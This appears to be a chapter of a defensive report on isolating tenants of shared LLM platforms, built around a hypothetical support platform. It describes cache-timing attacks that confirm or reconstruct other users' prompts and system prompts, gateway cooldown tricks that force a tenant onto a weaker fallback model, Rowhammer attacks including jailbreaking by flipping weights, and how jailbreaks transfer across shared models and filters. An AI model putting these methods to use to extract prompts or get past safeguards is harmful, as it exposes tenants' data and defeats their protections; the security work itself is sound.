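Suppose the university plans to close its chemistry department, and an administrator pastes the draft announcement into Larkdesk's assistant. The courier's clerk has come across what may be the first page. The clerk pastes that page into the assistant too, and times the reply. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, researchers measured such times for Nemotron, a small open model. With their figures, the exchange would look like this:

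| Request | Opening already in the cache? | Time to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| The university sends the announcement | No | 786 milliseconds |
| The courier sends the same first page | Yes | 20 milliseconds |
| The courier sends an unrelated page | No | 786 milliseconds |

The clerk can tell from the fast reply that someone on the server recently sent that page, which suggests that the document is real. The reply does not identify the sender. The clerk gets only one valid test, because the test puts the page in the cache, and a second try would be fast even if no one else had sent the page.

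The two prompts have to match from the first token, so the clerk's test would work if only the shared platform instructions came before the pasted text. If Larkdesk also placed each tenant's own instructions before that text, the match would end at those instructions and the clerk would learn nothing.

Ordinary internet delays do not necessarily hide the timing difference between cached and uncached openings. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* repeated the measurements over a real connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds, and the times still separated the two perfectly for all four models tested. In simulations, random variation of about 100 milliseconds did not blur the difference, and 500 milliseconds blurred it only partly. However, the researchers ran their own server, and a busy commercial one would add further delays.

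### From confirming a guess to reading a prompt

Wu and colleagues presented their study at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025, and described it as the first to investigate the security risks of serving many tenants from one model. They showed that an attacker can reconstruct another user's prompt by guessing it one token at a time.

They relied on the order of the replies and not on how long each took. By default, when SGLang shares cached text, it first serves whichever waiting request has the longest match in the cache, so a correct guess overtakes the wrong ones. A second language model, run by the attacker, suggested likely next tokens. The results depended on what the attacker already knew:

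| What the attacker knew | What the attacker wanted | Prompts recovered at least in part | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template that users fill in | A user's entries | 99% | 99% |
| The user's entries and the model's answer | The hidden template | 98% | 91% |

An attacker who knows the template can recover private details with fewer requests. For a template with fields for a user's gender, age, weight and height, 60 requests were enough to recover all four. Without knowing the template, recovering a single unusual word could take thousands of requests.

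Wu and colleagues got these results under favourable conditions, attacking Llama 2 13B on one GPU that they ran themselves. Once more than about 200 simulated users were sending prompts, new text began to push the target out of memory before the attack had finished. In a public cloud, the attacker's requests would also have to reach the GPU that held the victim's text. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and SGLang's developers, and ByteDance acknowledged the leak.

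*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), a preprint posted some months earlier, used reply times to infer confidential system prompts (the instructions a developer places before the user's text) and other users' prompts.

Leaked instructions could help an attacker jailbreak a platform's assistant, because they often specify what it must refuse and which exceptions it may make. Someone who had read Larkdesk's instructions could write a bypass to fit them. This is an inference, since neither study used the text it recovered to attack a model's safeguards. The cache would also be a slow way to get the instructions. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully worded prompts made models output their instructions directly.

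### Where providers separate their customers' caches

A platform that rents its model cannot configure the provider's server, so it depends on how the provider separates customers' caches. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates them by organisation. Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an account, and allows 100 workspaces per organisation. Claude models rented through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud have caches separated by organisation.

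So although separate OpenAI projects would help Larkdesk cancel a stolen key, they would not separate its tenants' caches. If Larkdesk used Anthropic's own service, it could give each of its three tenants a workspace, but a platform with 101 tenants would have to put at least two of them in the same workspace.

Providers charge less for cached text, so their replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache. A gateway that passes this count on gives its customers a much clearer signal of cached text than response times do.

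Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways, each with two customers sharing one provider key. The first customer sent a long random text, the second sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second then sent something unrelated. With OpenAI's model, every gateway returned cached counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count shows the leak, because the second customer's request matched text that only the first had sent. The third confirms that caching was working, and the fourth shows that the gateway was not reporting a match for everything. Anthropic's model gave the same pattern when the request switched caching on. Google's automatic cache showed no matches between customers in any valid test.

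The leak also appeared in commercial services. On OpenRouter, one account could detect another's text with 12 of 28 popular models, and those 12 carried about a third of the 28 models' traffic. One model showed no leak on the route tested, and the results for the other 15 were inconclusive or missing. The leak disappeared when each customer supplied its own provider key, on the route where the researchers tested this.

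Recovering unknown text from a commercial service was much harder than confirming a guess. Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in a row on one service with 258 requests, including checks, but each word had only four possibilities. They calculate that 2,048 possibilities per word would require 98,370 requests. For a platform that rents its model, the more realistic danger is therefore that someone could confirm that a known document or set of instructions is in use.

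Larkdesk's chat window would not normally show token counts, so its tenants would have to rely on timing. A platform that gives tenants API access with itemised usage could easily pass on the counts without realising what tenants could learn from them.

### Keeping tenants' caches apart

#### A salt for each tenant

vLLM finds cached text by a key that it calculates from the text itself. A platform can separate its tenants by adding a salt, a secret value that differs for each tenant. In simplified form, for a tenant with salt *s* and a prompt divided into blocks *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the keys are

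*k*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*s*, *b*<sub>1</sub>) and *k*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*k*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *H* is a hash function. Each key depends on the one before it, so the courier's keys differ from the university's from the first block onward, even when the text is identical. The courier's clerk would get a slow reply whether or not the university had sent the announcement.

Larkdesk would have to derive the salt from the login, just as it should derive a tool's tenant. When Sun and colleagues let customers choose their own salt, a customer who chose another's salt shared that customer's cache again. Every step on the way to the model also has to pass the salt on, but LiteLLM's chat interface dropped it.

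A platform that hosts its own model can use vLLM's salt. No provider that Sun and colleagues measured offers its customers an equivalent with a security guarantee. In their tests, an OpenAI field had the same effect, but OpenAI documents it as a way to group requests, not as access control, so a platform can't rely on it for security.

Complete separation requires each tenant to have its own cached copy of text that everyone uses. A platform can avoid most of this duplication by applying the salt only after the shared instructions. In the price model that Sun and colleagues used, reading a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price and writing one costs 1.25 times as much as normal. If Larkdesk's instructions are 2,000 tokens long, reading them costs as much as 200 ordinary tokens and writing them as much as 2,500.

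With complete separation, Larkdesk's three busy tenants would need two extra writes whenever the cache expired, which is hardly noticeable. A platform with thousands of tenants who each ask an occasional question might need a write for nearly every question, so applying the salt later would avoid far more writes there. Its engineers would have to make sure no cached block contained both shared and private text.

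#### Sharing only text that seems safe

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, a system designed to share more than the platform's own instructions. It treats every new block as private to the user who sent it. Simple rules then check for patterns such as telephone numbers, and a small language model checks for less obvious personal information. If the small model's result is uncertain, the main model classifies the block using the recent conversation. SafeKV reuses a block for other users only after it passes these checks, and makes it private again if the pattern of use looks like probing.

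In tests with several models, attackers failed more than 94% of the time on average to tell cached sensitive text from uncached text. This protection is good but weaker than a salt, which does not depend on judging what the text means. The main model checks only the cases the small model was unsure about, so it cannot catch the small model's confident mistakes.

SafeKV's definition of sensitive text is also too narrow for businesses. Its classifiers mostly detect personal data, which might not appear in the university's announcement and almost certainly doesn't appear in Larkdesk's confidential instructions. An operator can add keywords, but would have to know in advance what each tenant considers secret.

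#### Tracking who owns data on the GPU

A server can also send one user's data to another because of a bug or because an attacker has taken control of it. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this using a known flaw in an older version of vLLM. Two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and the altered server greeted both as Alice because it used her cached text for both replies.

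The GIFT system encrypts each user's text with a separate key, so the main serving software never handles it in readable form. A small trusted program decrypts the text just before it goes to the GPU and records which user owns each region of the GPU's memory. It blocks calculations that would mix two users' data and encrypts every result with its owner's key. A version called GIFT-CC uses special hardware to also protect the data from the company running the server.

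GIFT would not stop the courier's clerk from timing replies, because Shi and colleagues exclude such indirect signals from the attacks they consider. A platform worried about both problems would also need a salt.

The reported costs measure different things, so they do not give a simple ranking:

| Defence | Cost |
|---|---|
| A separate cache for each user, with much the same effect as a salt | First token 2.3–8.9% later with Llama 2 13B and 8.3–38.9% later with Llama 2 70B |
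| Complete separation for long shared instructions, in Sun and colleagues' price model | 2.29–3.14 times the price of an unprotected cache |
| Separation after the shared instructions, in the same model | 1.7–2.5% more than an unprotected cache |
| SafeKV | Up to 40.58% less added delay than complete separation, and up to 2.66 times the throughput |
| GIFT | Up to 5% less throughput |
| GIFT-CC | Usually up to 7% less throughput, and 10.7% less with one common speed-up technique |

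Chu and colleagues also considered adding delays to hide the timing difference between cached and uncached replies. They rejected this because cached replies would have to be nearly as slow as uncached ones, which would remove most of the benefit of caching.

### Saved conversations in llama.cpp

The clearest breach in a model server occurred in llama-server and involved no guessing or timing. llama-server is the component of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, that lets several clients use one model. If an administrator enables a particular option, clients can save a conversation's cached state to disk and restore it later. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* found that llama-server checks whether a client has a valid key, but not whether the saved state belongs to that client.

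This missing check explains the 200 successful restorations in 200 trials. In each trial, the first client's conversation contained a random secret. After the second client had restored the conversation, the researchers asked the model to continue it and looked for the secret in its reply. It appeared in 126 of the 200 trials, or 63%:

| Model | Secret repeated |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 50 of 50 |
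| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 1 of 50 |

Phi-4's result in the last row does not mean that running it protects clients. The server gives the second client the whole conversation before the model writes anything, and the table shows only how often each model repeated one detail when it carried on. A client who didn't see the secret at first would still have the restored conversation and could question the model about it. The server has to refuse the restoration, which means recording who owns each saved state and checking the owner on every read, as Dify should have done with its document previews.

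The number of affected platforms is unclear. A platform is affected only if the option is on and a tenant can reach llama-server's restore function. In Larkdesk, the orchestrator sits between tenants and the model server, so the clerk could reach that function only if Larkdesk had exposed it. The researchers counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers on the open internet on 4 July 2026, but did not test whether strangers could restore conversations on them. They reported the flaw to the maintainers, and the paper mentions no fix.

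llama-server also leaves text behind in the computer's ordinary memory. After twelve tenants had used it in turn, the researchers found readable prompts from eleven of them. Clearing some of the affected memory after use removed 69% of the leftover text, yet something remained from the same eleven tenants. Reading it requires a program on the server itself, so this would matter most after another failure, such as an escape from a code sandbox on the same machine.

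### A memory fault that redirects a request

vLLM stores cached text in numbered blocks and keeps a table of which blocks each request should read. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, showed that corrupting one entry in this table can make a request read another tenant's text. If the fault hits the attacker's request, the answer may reveal the victim's conversation. If it hits the victim's request, the attacker's text can change the victim's answer. In 248 simulated medical enquiries, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers, depending on the model and who judged them, recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question.

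The attack is difficult to carry out. Wang and colleagues caused the fault with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in one part of a memory chip by intensively reading a neighbouring part. An attacker would normally have to run a program on the same physical machine, find vulnerable memory, and corrupt a useful entry while the victim's text is still in the cache. Someone who can only type into Larkdesk's chat window could not do this. The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related server, nevertheless confirmed the flaw and proposed patches that check the table's entries.

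Some related attacks do get past safeguards. Wang and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, in which other researchers used Rowhammer to change a model's weights and jailbreak it. Every tenant using that copy of the model would presumably lose the same protection, even though nobody had written a jailbreak prompt. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which attackers planted cache entries that were wrongly reused for later requests, letting harmful content through moderation. vLLM has since added countermeasures against that attack.

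### Gateways that share records of failures

A platform's gateway can often choose among several deployments, each a separate place where a model runs. When one fails, the gateway puts it on cooldown, meaning it sends no requests there for a few seconds. This usually helps everyone, because the gateway won't send the university's request to a deployment that has just failed for the courier.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooldown Landmines* that LiteLLM shares these records among tenants even when a failure affects only one tenant. They tested version 1.99.0 of the gateway and found two ways one tenant could push another onto a fallback model.

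#### Requests that never reached a model

LiteLLM can limit how many requests each tenant makes per minute. When a tenant went over its limit, LiteLLM rejected the extra requests without contacting any model. But if a rejected request named a particular deployment, LiteLLM recorded the rejection as a failure of that deployment. Two such rejections were enough to put both of another tenant's main deployments on cooldown, even though they were working normally, and send that tenant to its fallback.

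The attacker has to know the deployments' internal identifiers. LiteLLM can disclose one in its replies, but the researchers supplied the identifiers themselves and did not measure how hard they would be to find.

Gao and colleagues stopped this attack by having the gateway mark its own rejections so that they no longer count against a deployment. The attacker's requests still failed, but the other tenant stayed on its main model.

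#### Cooldowns that outlast the problem

The second method uses requests that the gateway accepts. A tenant can stay within its own limit and temporarily use up a deployment's capacity. The deployment then returns a rate-limit error, and LiteLLM puts it on cooldown for all tenants. If capacity returns after one second and the cooldown lasts five, no tenant can use the deployment for the four seconds after it recovers.

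An attacker can extend the disruption by repeating the bursts. In one test without limits on individual tenants, the attacker was active at most about 4% of the time, yet roughly two-thirds of the other tenant's requests failed.

The remedy is to keep a separate rate-limit record for each tenant. The tenant that caused the error still has to wait, but the others can try the deployment. Real server faults stay on the shared record. Gao and colleagues compared this version with the original LiteLLM in five pairs of runs, sending 60 requests from the other tenant after the main deployments had recovered. The original sent 54 of them to the fallback model, while the version with separate records sent none.

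Separate records also make each tenant discover an overloaded deployment on its own. When 64 tenants met the same overload, they sent it a median of 209 requests, compared with 15 under the shared record. The extra requests might be a problem for a platform that pays for a fixed quota, but all the test requests sent after the recovery succeeded, compared with none before. The extra storage is small. For 1,024 tenants and two deployments, it grew from 2 records to 2,048, or 368 kilobytes. With 16 tenants and no faults, the median response time rose from about 19 to 25 milliseconds.

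After a real server fault with only four tenants, the original version served 35 of 40 requests as soon as the server recovered, but the modified version served 13, a difference that remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues still listed disclosure to LiteLLM's maintainers as pending, so a platform's copy may not contain either repair.

The Kong gateway has the same weakness as LiteLLM. An optional form of health checking in Kong let one user's failures block a second user from working servers. Regular test requests from the gateway restored access after about nine seconds.

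#### What a forced fallback could do to safeguards

A fallback keeps the service running but may break a tenant's rules about where its requests go. In one experiment, a tenant wanted its requests to stay in a particular region. When every deployment in that region was on cooldown, the gateway sent all 20 test requests elsewhere. With the fallback disabled, all 20 failed.

One tenant could presumably weaken another's safeguards in the same way. If Larkdesk's fallback is a weaker model, or one without the provider's usual classifier, the courier could push the university's requests onto it. Hidden instructions that the main model would have ignored might then work on the university's assistant. This is an inference from the region experiment and from the finding that attacks on strong models often carry over to weaker ones. Gao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or compare the safeguards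 of two models.

They did test one way missing models can change a decision. Five voters answered multiple-choice questions, and the attacker, who controlled one of them, always gave the same answer. Putting the other four voters' deployments on cooldown left only the attacker's vote and reversed all eight decisions that had gone against it. A platform that asks several models to vote on whether a request is safe could fail the same way. Requiring at least three valid votes prevented the reversals, but the group then reached no decision on any of the nine questions.

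## Design options for limiting the number of tenants affected

Many flaws in platform and model-serving software have specific fixes, such as checking who owns a saved conversation. A platform must also decide how much its tenants share, because this determines how many of them the next flaw can affect. To compare the options, suppose Larkdesk has grown from three tenants to 1,000.

### Ten tenants on average, or all 1,000 at once

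Suppose each of Larkdesk's 1,000 tenants has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 tenants fail each year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Larkdesk would expect between 4 and 16 failures in most years.

Now suppose that all 1,000 tenants depend on one component, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and affects all of them when it does. The average is still 10 failures a year, but Larkdesk has none in about 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other.

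Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two. If *N* tenants each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two tenants' failures, the standard deviation is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

For Larkdesk, the variation rises from 3 with no correlation to 10 when *ρ* is 0.01, 32 when it is 0.1 and nearly 100 when it is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the variation, and it would be very hard to detect from a few years of incident records.

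Larkdesk's staff could help ten tenants answer their messages by hand for a week, but not 1,000. An individual tenant has less reason to care, since its own risk is 1% either way. Tenants may therefore be unwilling to pay for a design whose main benefit is that they don't all fail together.

In *CyberInsecurity*, security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft's software, saying that the dominance of one company's products was itself a security risk. They warned that dependence on one operating system could let critical infrastructure be disrupted "in a single blow" (quoted in a blog post, *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). They concluded that "The goal must be to break the monoculture". Monoculture is a farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

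*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines what happens when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. It found that the group can be worse off even if the algorithm is better for each member on its own, according to the summary in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026). Larkdesk's tenants could be in this position. Each may be safest with the most robust model available, but if they all use it, one bypass could work on all of them.

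A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates a limit on the welfare lost in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. But that model has no attacker looking for a shared weakness, so the result gives Larkdesk little reassurance.

### A separate instance for each tenant

The most obvious way to keep tenants from failing together is to give each one its own copy of everything. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* calls this a silo, and calls it a pool when tenants share resources. A failure in a silo will probably affect only that tenant, whereas an outage in a pool will probably affect every tenant.

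Silos become harder to manage as a platform grows. AWS considers 20 separate accounts manageable but expects a thousand to slow a platform's operations. Each silo also has idle equipment whenever its tenant is inactive. Some platforms therefore offer silos only to customers who pay extra, and require those customers to run the same software version as everyone else.

A platform can also mix the two, an approach AWS calls a bridge. For example, tenants might share the servers that run the application but have separate databases. Wiz reserves full separation for very sensitive data or for risky functions such as running code. On Larkdesk, a bridge could give each tenant its own search index and code sandbox while all 1,000 tenants shared one model. A flaw like the one in Dify's sandbox would then expose only the code of the tenant that exploited it.

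Larkdesk could also separate its tenants into groups. Microsoft describes a design called deployment stamps, in which a platform runs a separate copy of its whole set-up for each group. With 20 stamps of 50 tenants, Larkdesk would have only 20 copies to run, and someone who broke through the boundary between tenants in one stamp could reach at most 49 others.

#### What the Burn-After-Use tests measured

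*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested silos for language models. The tenants were the personnel, finance and research departments of a simulated company. Each had its own model instance, confidential documents and search database. The system was also supposed to delete the contents of each conversation after use.

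The researchers ran 127 tests, of which 55 concerned the separation between departments:

| Test | Attempts or log entries | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing or stealing database credentials | 35 | 2 |
| Looking for other departments' data in shared logs | 20 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues report these results as a 92% defence success rate. The 55 tests excluded attacks through prompts, so the rate reflects the security of passwords and logging more than that of language models. In a separate experiment, one department's model never revealed another department's documents when asked, but it had never received those documents, and the researchers do not report how many prompts they tried.

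They also did not run the same tests on departments that shared an instance, so the 92% does not show how much the separation helped. The leaks in the logs are more informative, because data crossed between departments through a common logging system even though their models and databases were separate. Larkdesk would have to look for similar gaps in its billing, monitoring and support tools, which silos usually share.

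The other 72 tests checked whether deletion worked when something went wrong. Files stayed on the user's device in 3 of 30 tests in which the software crashed or the operating system interrupted it. Data stayed on the server in 4 of 30 tests, after network faults, a server crash or a locked file. The overall success rate of 76.75% is less meaningful because it gives equal weight to four kinds of test, two of which had only 12 attempts in total.

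#### Why copying the model does not stop a jailbreak

Suppose Larkdesk puts the same open model on 1,000 separate servers. A student finds a jailbreak in the university's chat window and publishes it. Anyone can then type it into the courier's chat window, where an identical copy of the model will process it in the same way, apart from randomness in how the model generates text. The attacker reuses the jailbreak without crossing any boundary between the two servers.

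Separation protects tenants from failures that can only spread through a shared component, such as a leaked file or an overloaded server. Wiz recommends duplicating shared components to limit the damage from a vulnerability, except for the foundation model, which holds none of the tenants' data. Duplicating the model would also be expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the equipment for one large model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even at $20,000 each, 1,000 instances would cost $20 million.

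Using a second copy of the model as a safety check has a similar weakness, because both copies can fail on the same inputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this makes agents built on the same model less useful as backups for one another.

#### Accounts that belong to the tenants

One cheaper kind of separation limits how many tenants a suspension affects. Microsoft describes an arrangement in which a tenant opens its own Azure OpenAI account and lets the platform use it. If the provider suspended the university's account over a student's jailbreak, the other 999 tenants would keep their assistants. They would still lose their assistants if the provider withdrew the model from everyone.

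The tenant has to manage the account, which may suit a university with its own engineers better than a dental clinic. The platform may also hold credentials for many tenants' accounts. Microsoft considers this a potential security liability, since an attacker who broke into Larkdesk could steal them all.

### Separate filters for each tenant

If tenants share a model, Larkdesk can still give them different filters, so that a jailbreak that works for one tenant may fail for another. AWS and Azure both make this easy. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that one account can have many guardrails (sets of filters), each with different settings. On Azure, a platform can choose a guardrail for each deployment, agent or request. Larkdesk could therefore keep a single deployment and apply the university's guardrail only to the university's messages.

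#### One classifier with different settings

Whether this protects against a common bypass depends on what differs between the guardrails. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a classifier assigns each message a level of confidence that it is harmful, and the tenant's setting determines which levels the filter blocks:

| Classifier's confidence that the message is harmful | Low setting | Medium setting | High setting |
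|---|---|---|---|
| High | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Low | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The strictest setting would stop some jailbreaks that the others miss, but a request in the bottom row still passes the content filters of all 1,000 tenants. Azure's guardrails have a similar limitation. In April 2026, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum explained that the guardrails rely on the company's Content Safety models and are not a separate safety engine.

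Tenants can also add their own rules. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes rules based on forbidden topics, blocked words, and patterns for sensitive data such as account numbers. Word lists and patterns differ between tenants, but an attacker can often get around a word list by rephrasing the request, because the list only catches exact matches.

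Bedrock offers two versions of its classifiers. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the Standard tier as more robust against prompt attacks than the older Classic tier. Larkdesk could put half its tenants on each tier so that they don't all rely on the same version, but this would leave 500 of them with the weaker protection.

#### How much a second vendor's filter might help

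Larkdesk could instead buy some tenants' filters from another company. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that helps to estimate the benefit. If two filters miss fractions *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

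They apply it to filters stacked around one model, but it also describes two tenants with different filters. Suppose the courier's and the university's filters each miss 10% of attacks:

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both filters | Chance that an attack that passes the courier's filter also passes the university's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the university and the courier use the same classifier, but the university's strict setting misses 5% of attacks and the courier's lenient setting misses 10%, every attack that passes the university's filter also passes the courier's. Only half of the attacks that pass the courier's filter also pass the university's.

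Nobody seems to have published this correlation for commercial filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared seven safeguards, including a classifier, a text filter and checks on the model's internal activity. They tested them mainly on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard and compared which requests it succeeded on. The two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that.

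This does not prove that the safeguards have the same weaknesses. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the safeguard, and this difference accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the classifier. The attacker also wrote new prompts for each safeguard, so the test measured whether the same requests succeeded, not whether the same prompts did. Still, the result means Larkdesk can't assume that two filters fail independently just because they work differently.

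The classifier provided most of the protection. It cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, still succeeded 19% of the time. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% the researchers would have expected from the separate measurements.

#### What filters cannot separate

Shared filters can also fail for everyone at once. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it. The reply contains an error message, so Larkdesk's code could withhold any unfiltered answer. If the code lacked that check, all 1,000 tenants would lose their filter without knowing.

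The filters also slow the assistant down. Microsoft estimates that each point where a guardrail checks a request adds 50–100 milliseconds, so checking both the question and the answer would add roughly 100–200 milliseconds.

Wiz advises treating prompt and response filters as weak boundaries between tenants' data and using them only in addition to stronger ones.

### Several models

Larkdesk could divide its tenants into *k* equal groups and give each group a different model. If *t* is the transfer rate between any two of the models, a bypass of one of them affects an average of

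(*N*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*t*)

tenants. Suppose there are two groups and half of all bypasses transfer. A bypass affects the 500 tenants on the model where the attacker found it. It has a 50% chance of working on the other 500 too, which adds 250 on average, for a total of 750. With more models or other transfer rates, the averages are:

| Number of models | 10% transfer | 50% transfer | 90% transfer |
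|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 550 | 750 | 950 |
| 4 | 325 | 625 | 925 |
| 10 | 190 | 550 | 910 |

With 50% transfer, adding a second model lowers the average by 250 tenants, while going from four models to ten lowers it by only 75. The average never falls below *Nt*, which is 500 here, however many models are used.

#### More models to attack

These averages are per bypass, and having more models probably means more bypasses. Suppose attackers find one new bypass a year for each model. With one model, Larkdesk has one bypass a year, and it affects all 1,000 tenants. With two models and 50% transfer, it has two bypasses a year that affect an average of 750 tenants each, or 1,500 in total, counting tenants affected by both bypasses twice. One of the two will typically work on both models, so Larkdesk should still expect about one bypass a year that affects every tenant.

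The second model is more useful if attackers must divide limited time between the two models. In this example, it lowers the yearly total only if it raises the number of bypasses by less than a third.

The formula also assumes that bypasses transfer equally well in both directions. In the competitions described earlier, attacks that beat the strongest models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rarely true. If one of Larkdesk's models is weaker, the 500 tenants who use it are exposed to bypasses of that model and to most bypasses of the stronger one. Moving them to the stronger model would let a single bypass affect more tenants, but would probably make each tenant who moved safer.

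#### Models that differ in name only

An attacker may use more than one jailbreak, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find the smallest number of different attacks that would compromise a chosen share of a group of models and divide it by the number of models in the group. If Larkdesk used five models and an attacker needed at least two attacks to compromise four of them, its score for 80% of the group would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. A low score means that the models share weaknesses.

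Trying every combination of attacks would take too long, so the researchers' program searches for one attack that works on as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. It may miss a smaller combination, so it can overestimate the number of attacks needed.

In one experiment, 20 varied image classifiers were trained further on labels from a single "teacher" model. Afterward, it took noticeably fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85% of the group, although each classifier was about as easy to attack as before. Testing the classifiers one by one would therefore have missed the change. Groups of language models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also had lower scores than the corresponding parent groups.

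Larkdesk might therefore choose models from five companies without getting five different sets of weaknesses. The tests gave the attacker full access to the models, more than an attacker would have against a rented model, so the exact scores would not apply to Larkdesk. But the results add to the evidence that training one model on another's answers makes the two more likely to fail together.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also found that, among agents acting in financial markets, failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. These failures were not jailbreaks, and models from the same provider did tend to share vulnerabilities in the competition tests. The safest course for Larkdesk would be to test each candidate model against known bypasses and choose by the results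 rather than by provider.

#### Fallback during an outage

A second model is more clearly useful when the first stops working. On 30 July 2026, a fault at a model provider disrupted Claude Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot for about an hour, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026). GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) records another disruption on 1 August, which lasted about 20 minutes. Both times, GitHub told users to pick another model or select "Auto", which leaves the choice to Copilot.

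Neither outage involved a jailbreak, but a fallback can help in much the same way when a provider withdraws a model. The fallback has to remain available after the event that removes the first model. If the provider suspended Larkdesk's whole account, Larkdesk would lose every model under that account and would need a fallback from a second provider.

If 500 tenants normally use each of two models and one fails, the other needs enough capacity to handle twice its usual traffic. Otherwise, an outage that began with half the tenants could slow the assistant for all of them.

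Fallback partly undoes the separation between groups, because every tenant depends on the safeguards of both models. During an outage, a bypass of the remaining model could affect all 1,000 tenants. Larkdesk could limit the damage by turning off refunds and other risky tools whenever it switches to the fallback. Tenants could still search tickets and draft replies.

### Staged releases and switches for each tool

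Larkdesk does not have to give a new model to everyone on the same day. Microsoft lets a platform assign different model versions to different tenants' deployments, so Larkdesk could start with 10 tenants, expand to 100 and then include all 1,000. Suppose the new version has a serious weakness, and Larkdesk has a 50% chance of noticing it during each of the first two stages:

| When Larkdesk notices | Probability | Tenants exposed |
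|---|---|---|
| First stage | 50% | 10 |
| Second stage | 25% | 100 |
| After full release | 25% | 1,000 |

The average number of tenants exposed is 5 + 25 + 250, or 280, compared with 1,000 if Larkdesk released the model to everyone at once. Most of that average comes from the cases in which Larkdesk noticed too late, so a longer or more thorough trial would help more than extra stages.

The choice of the first ten tenants affects how much Larkdesk learns from the trial. AWS recommends that customers moving to Bedrock's newer filter tier start with noncritical workloads, which limits the harm if the filter blocks too much. But a little-used internal tool attracts few attackers, so a trial there might reveal little about jailbreaks. Larkdesk could compensate by running its own jailbreak attempts against the new version during the trial.

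Staging an urgent repair would be a mistake, because tenants would stay exposed until it reached them. But a repair can also cause problems, such as the extra false alarms after the Fable 5 fix. Larkdesk could reasonably stage ordinary upgrades but send urgent repairs to all tenants at once, as long as it can reverse them quickly.

Larkdesk can also limit what each tenant's assistant can do. In a guide from July 2025, AWS recommends managing agents from a control plane, the part of a platform that handles settings and policies for all its tenants. Tools, memory and guardrails can then differ from tenant to tenant. If someone began using hidden instructions to get refunds from the dental chain, Larkdesk could switch off the chain's refund tool without affecting its search or the other 999 tenants.

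The switches also reduce the damage an attack can do before anyone detects it. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 tenants use refunds and the tool is off for everyone else. At most 200 tenants could then lose money to a common bypass that makes the assistant issue refunds, although the bypass might still produce forbidden text for all 1,000.

Larkdesk's server has to enforce each switch by rejecting calls to a disabled tool, because telling the assistant not to use the tool would not be enough. If a tool stays on, tying it to a credential for one tenant keeps a hijacked assistant out of other tenants' records.

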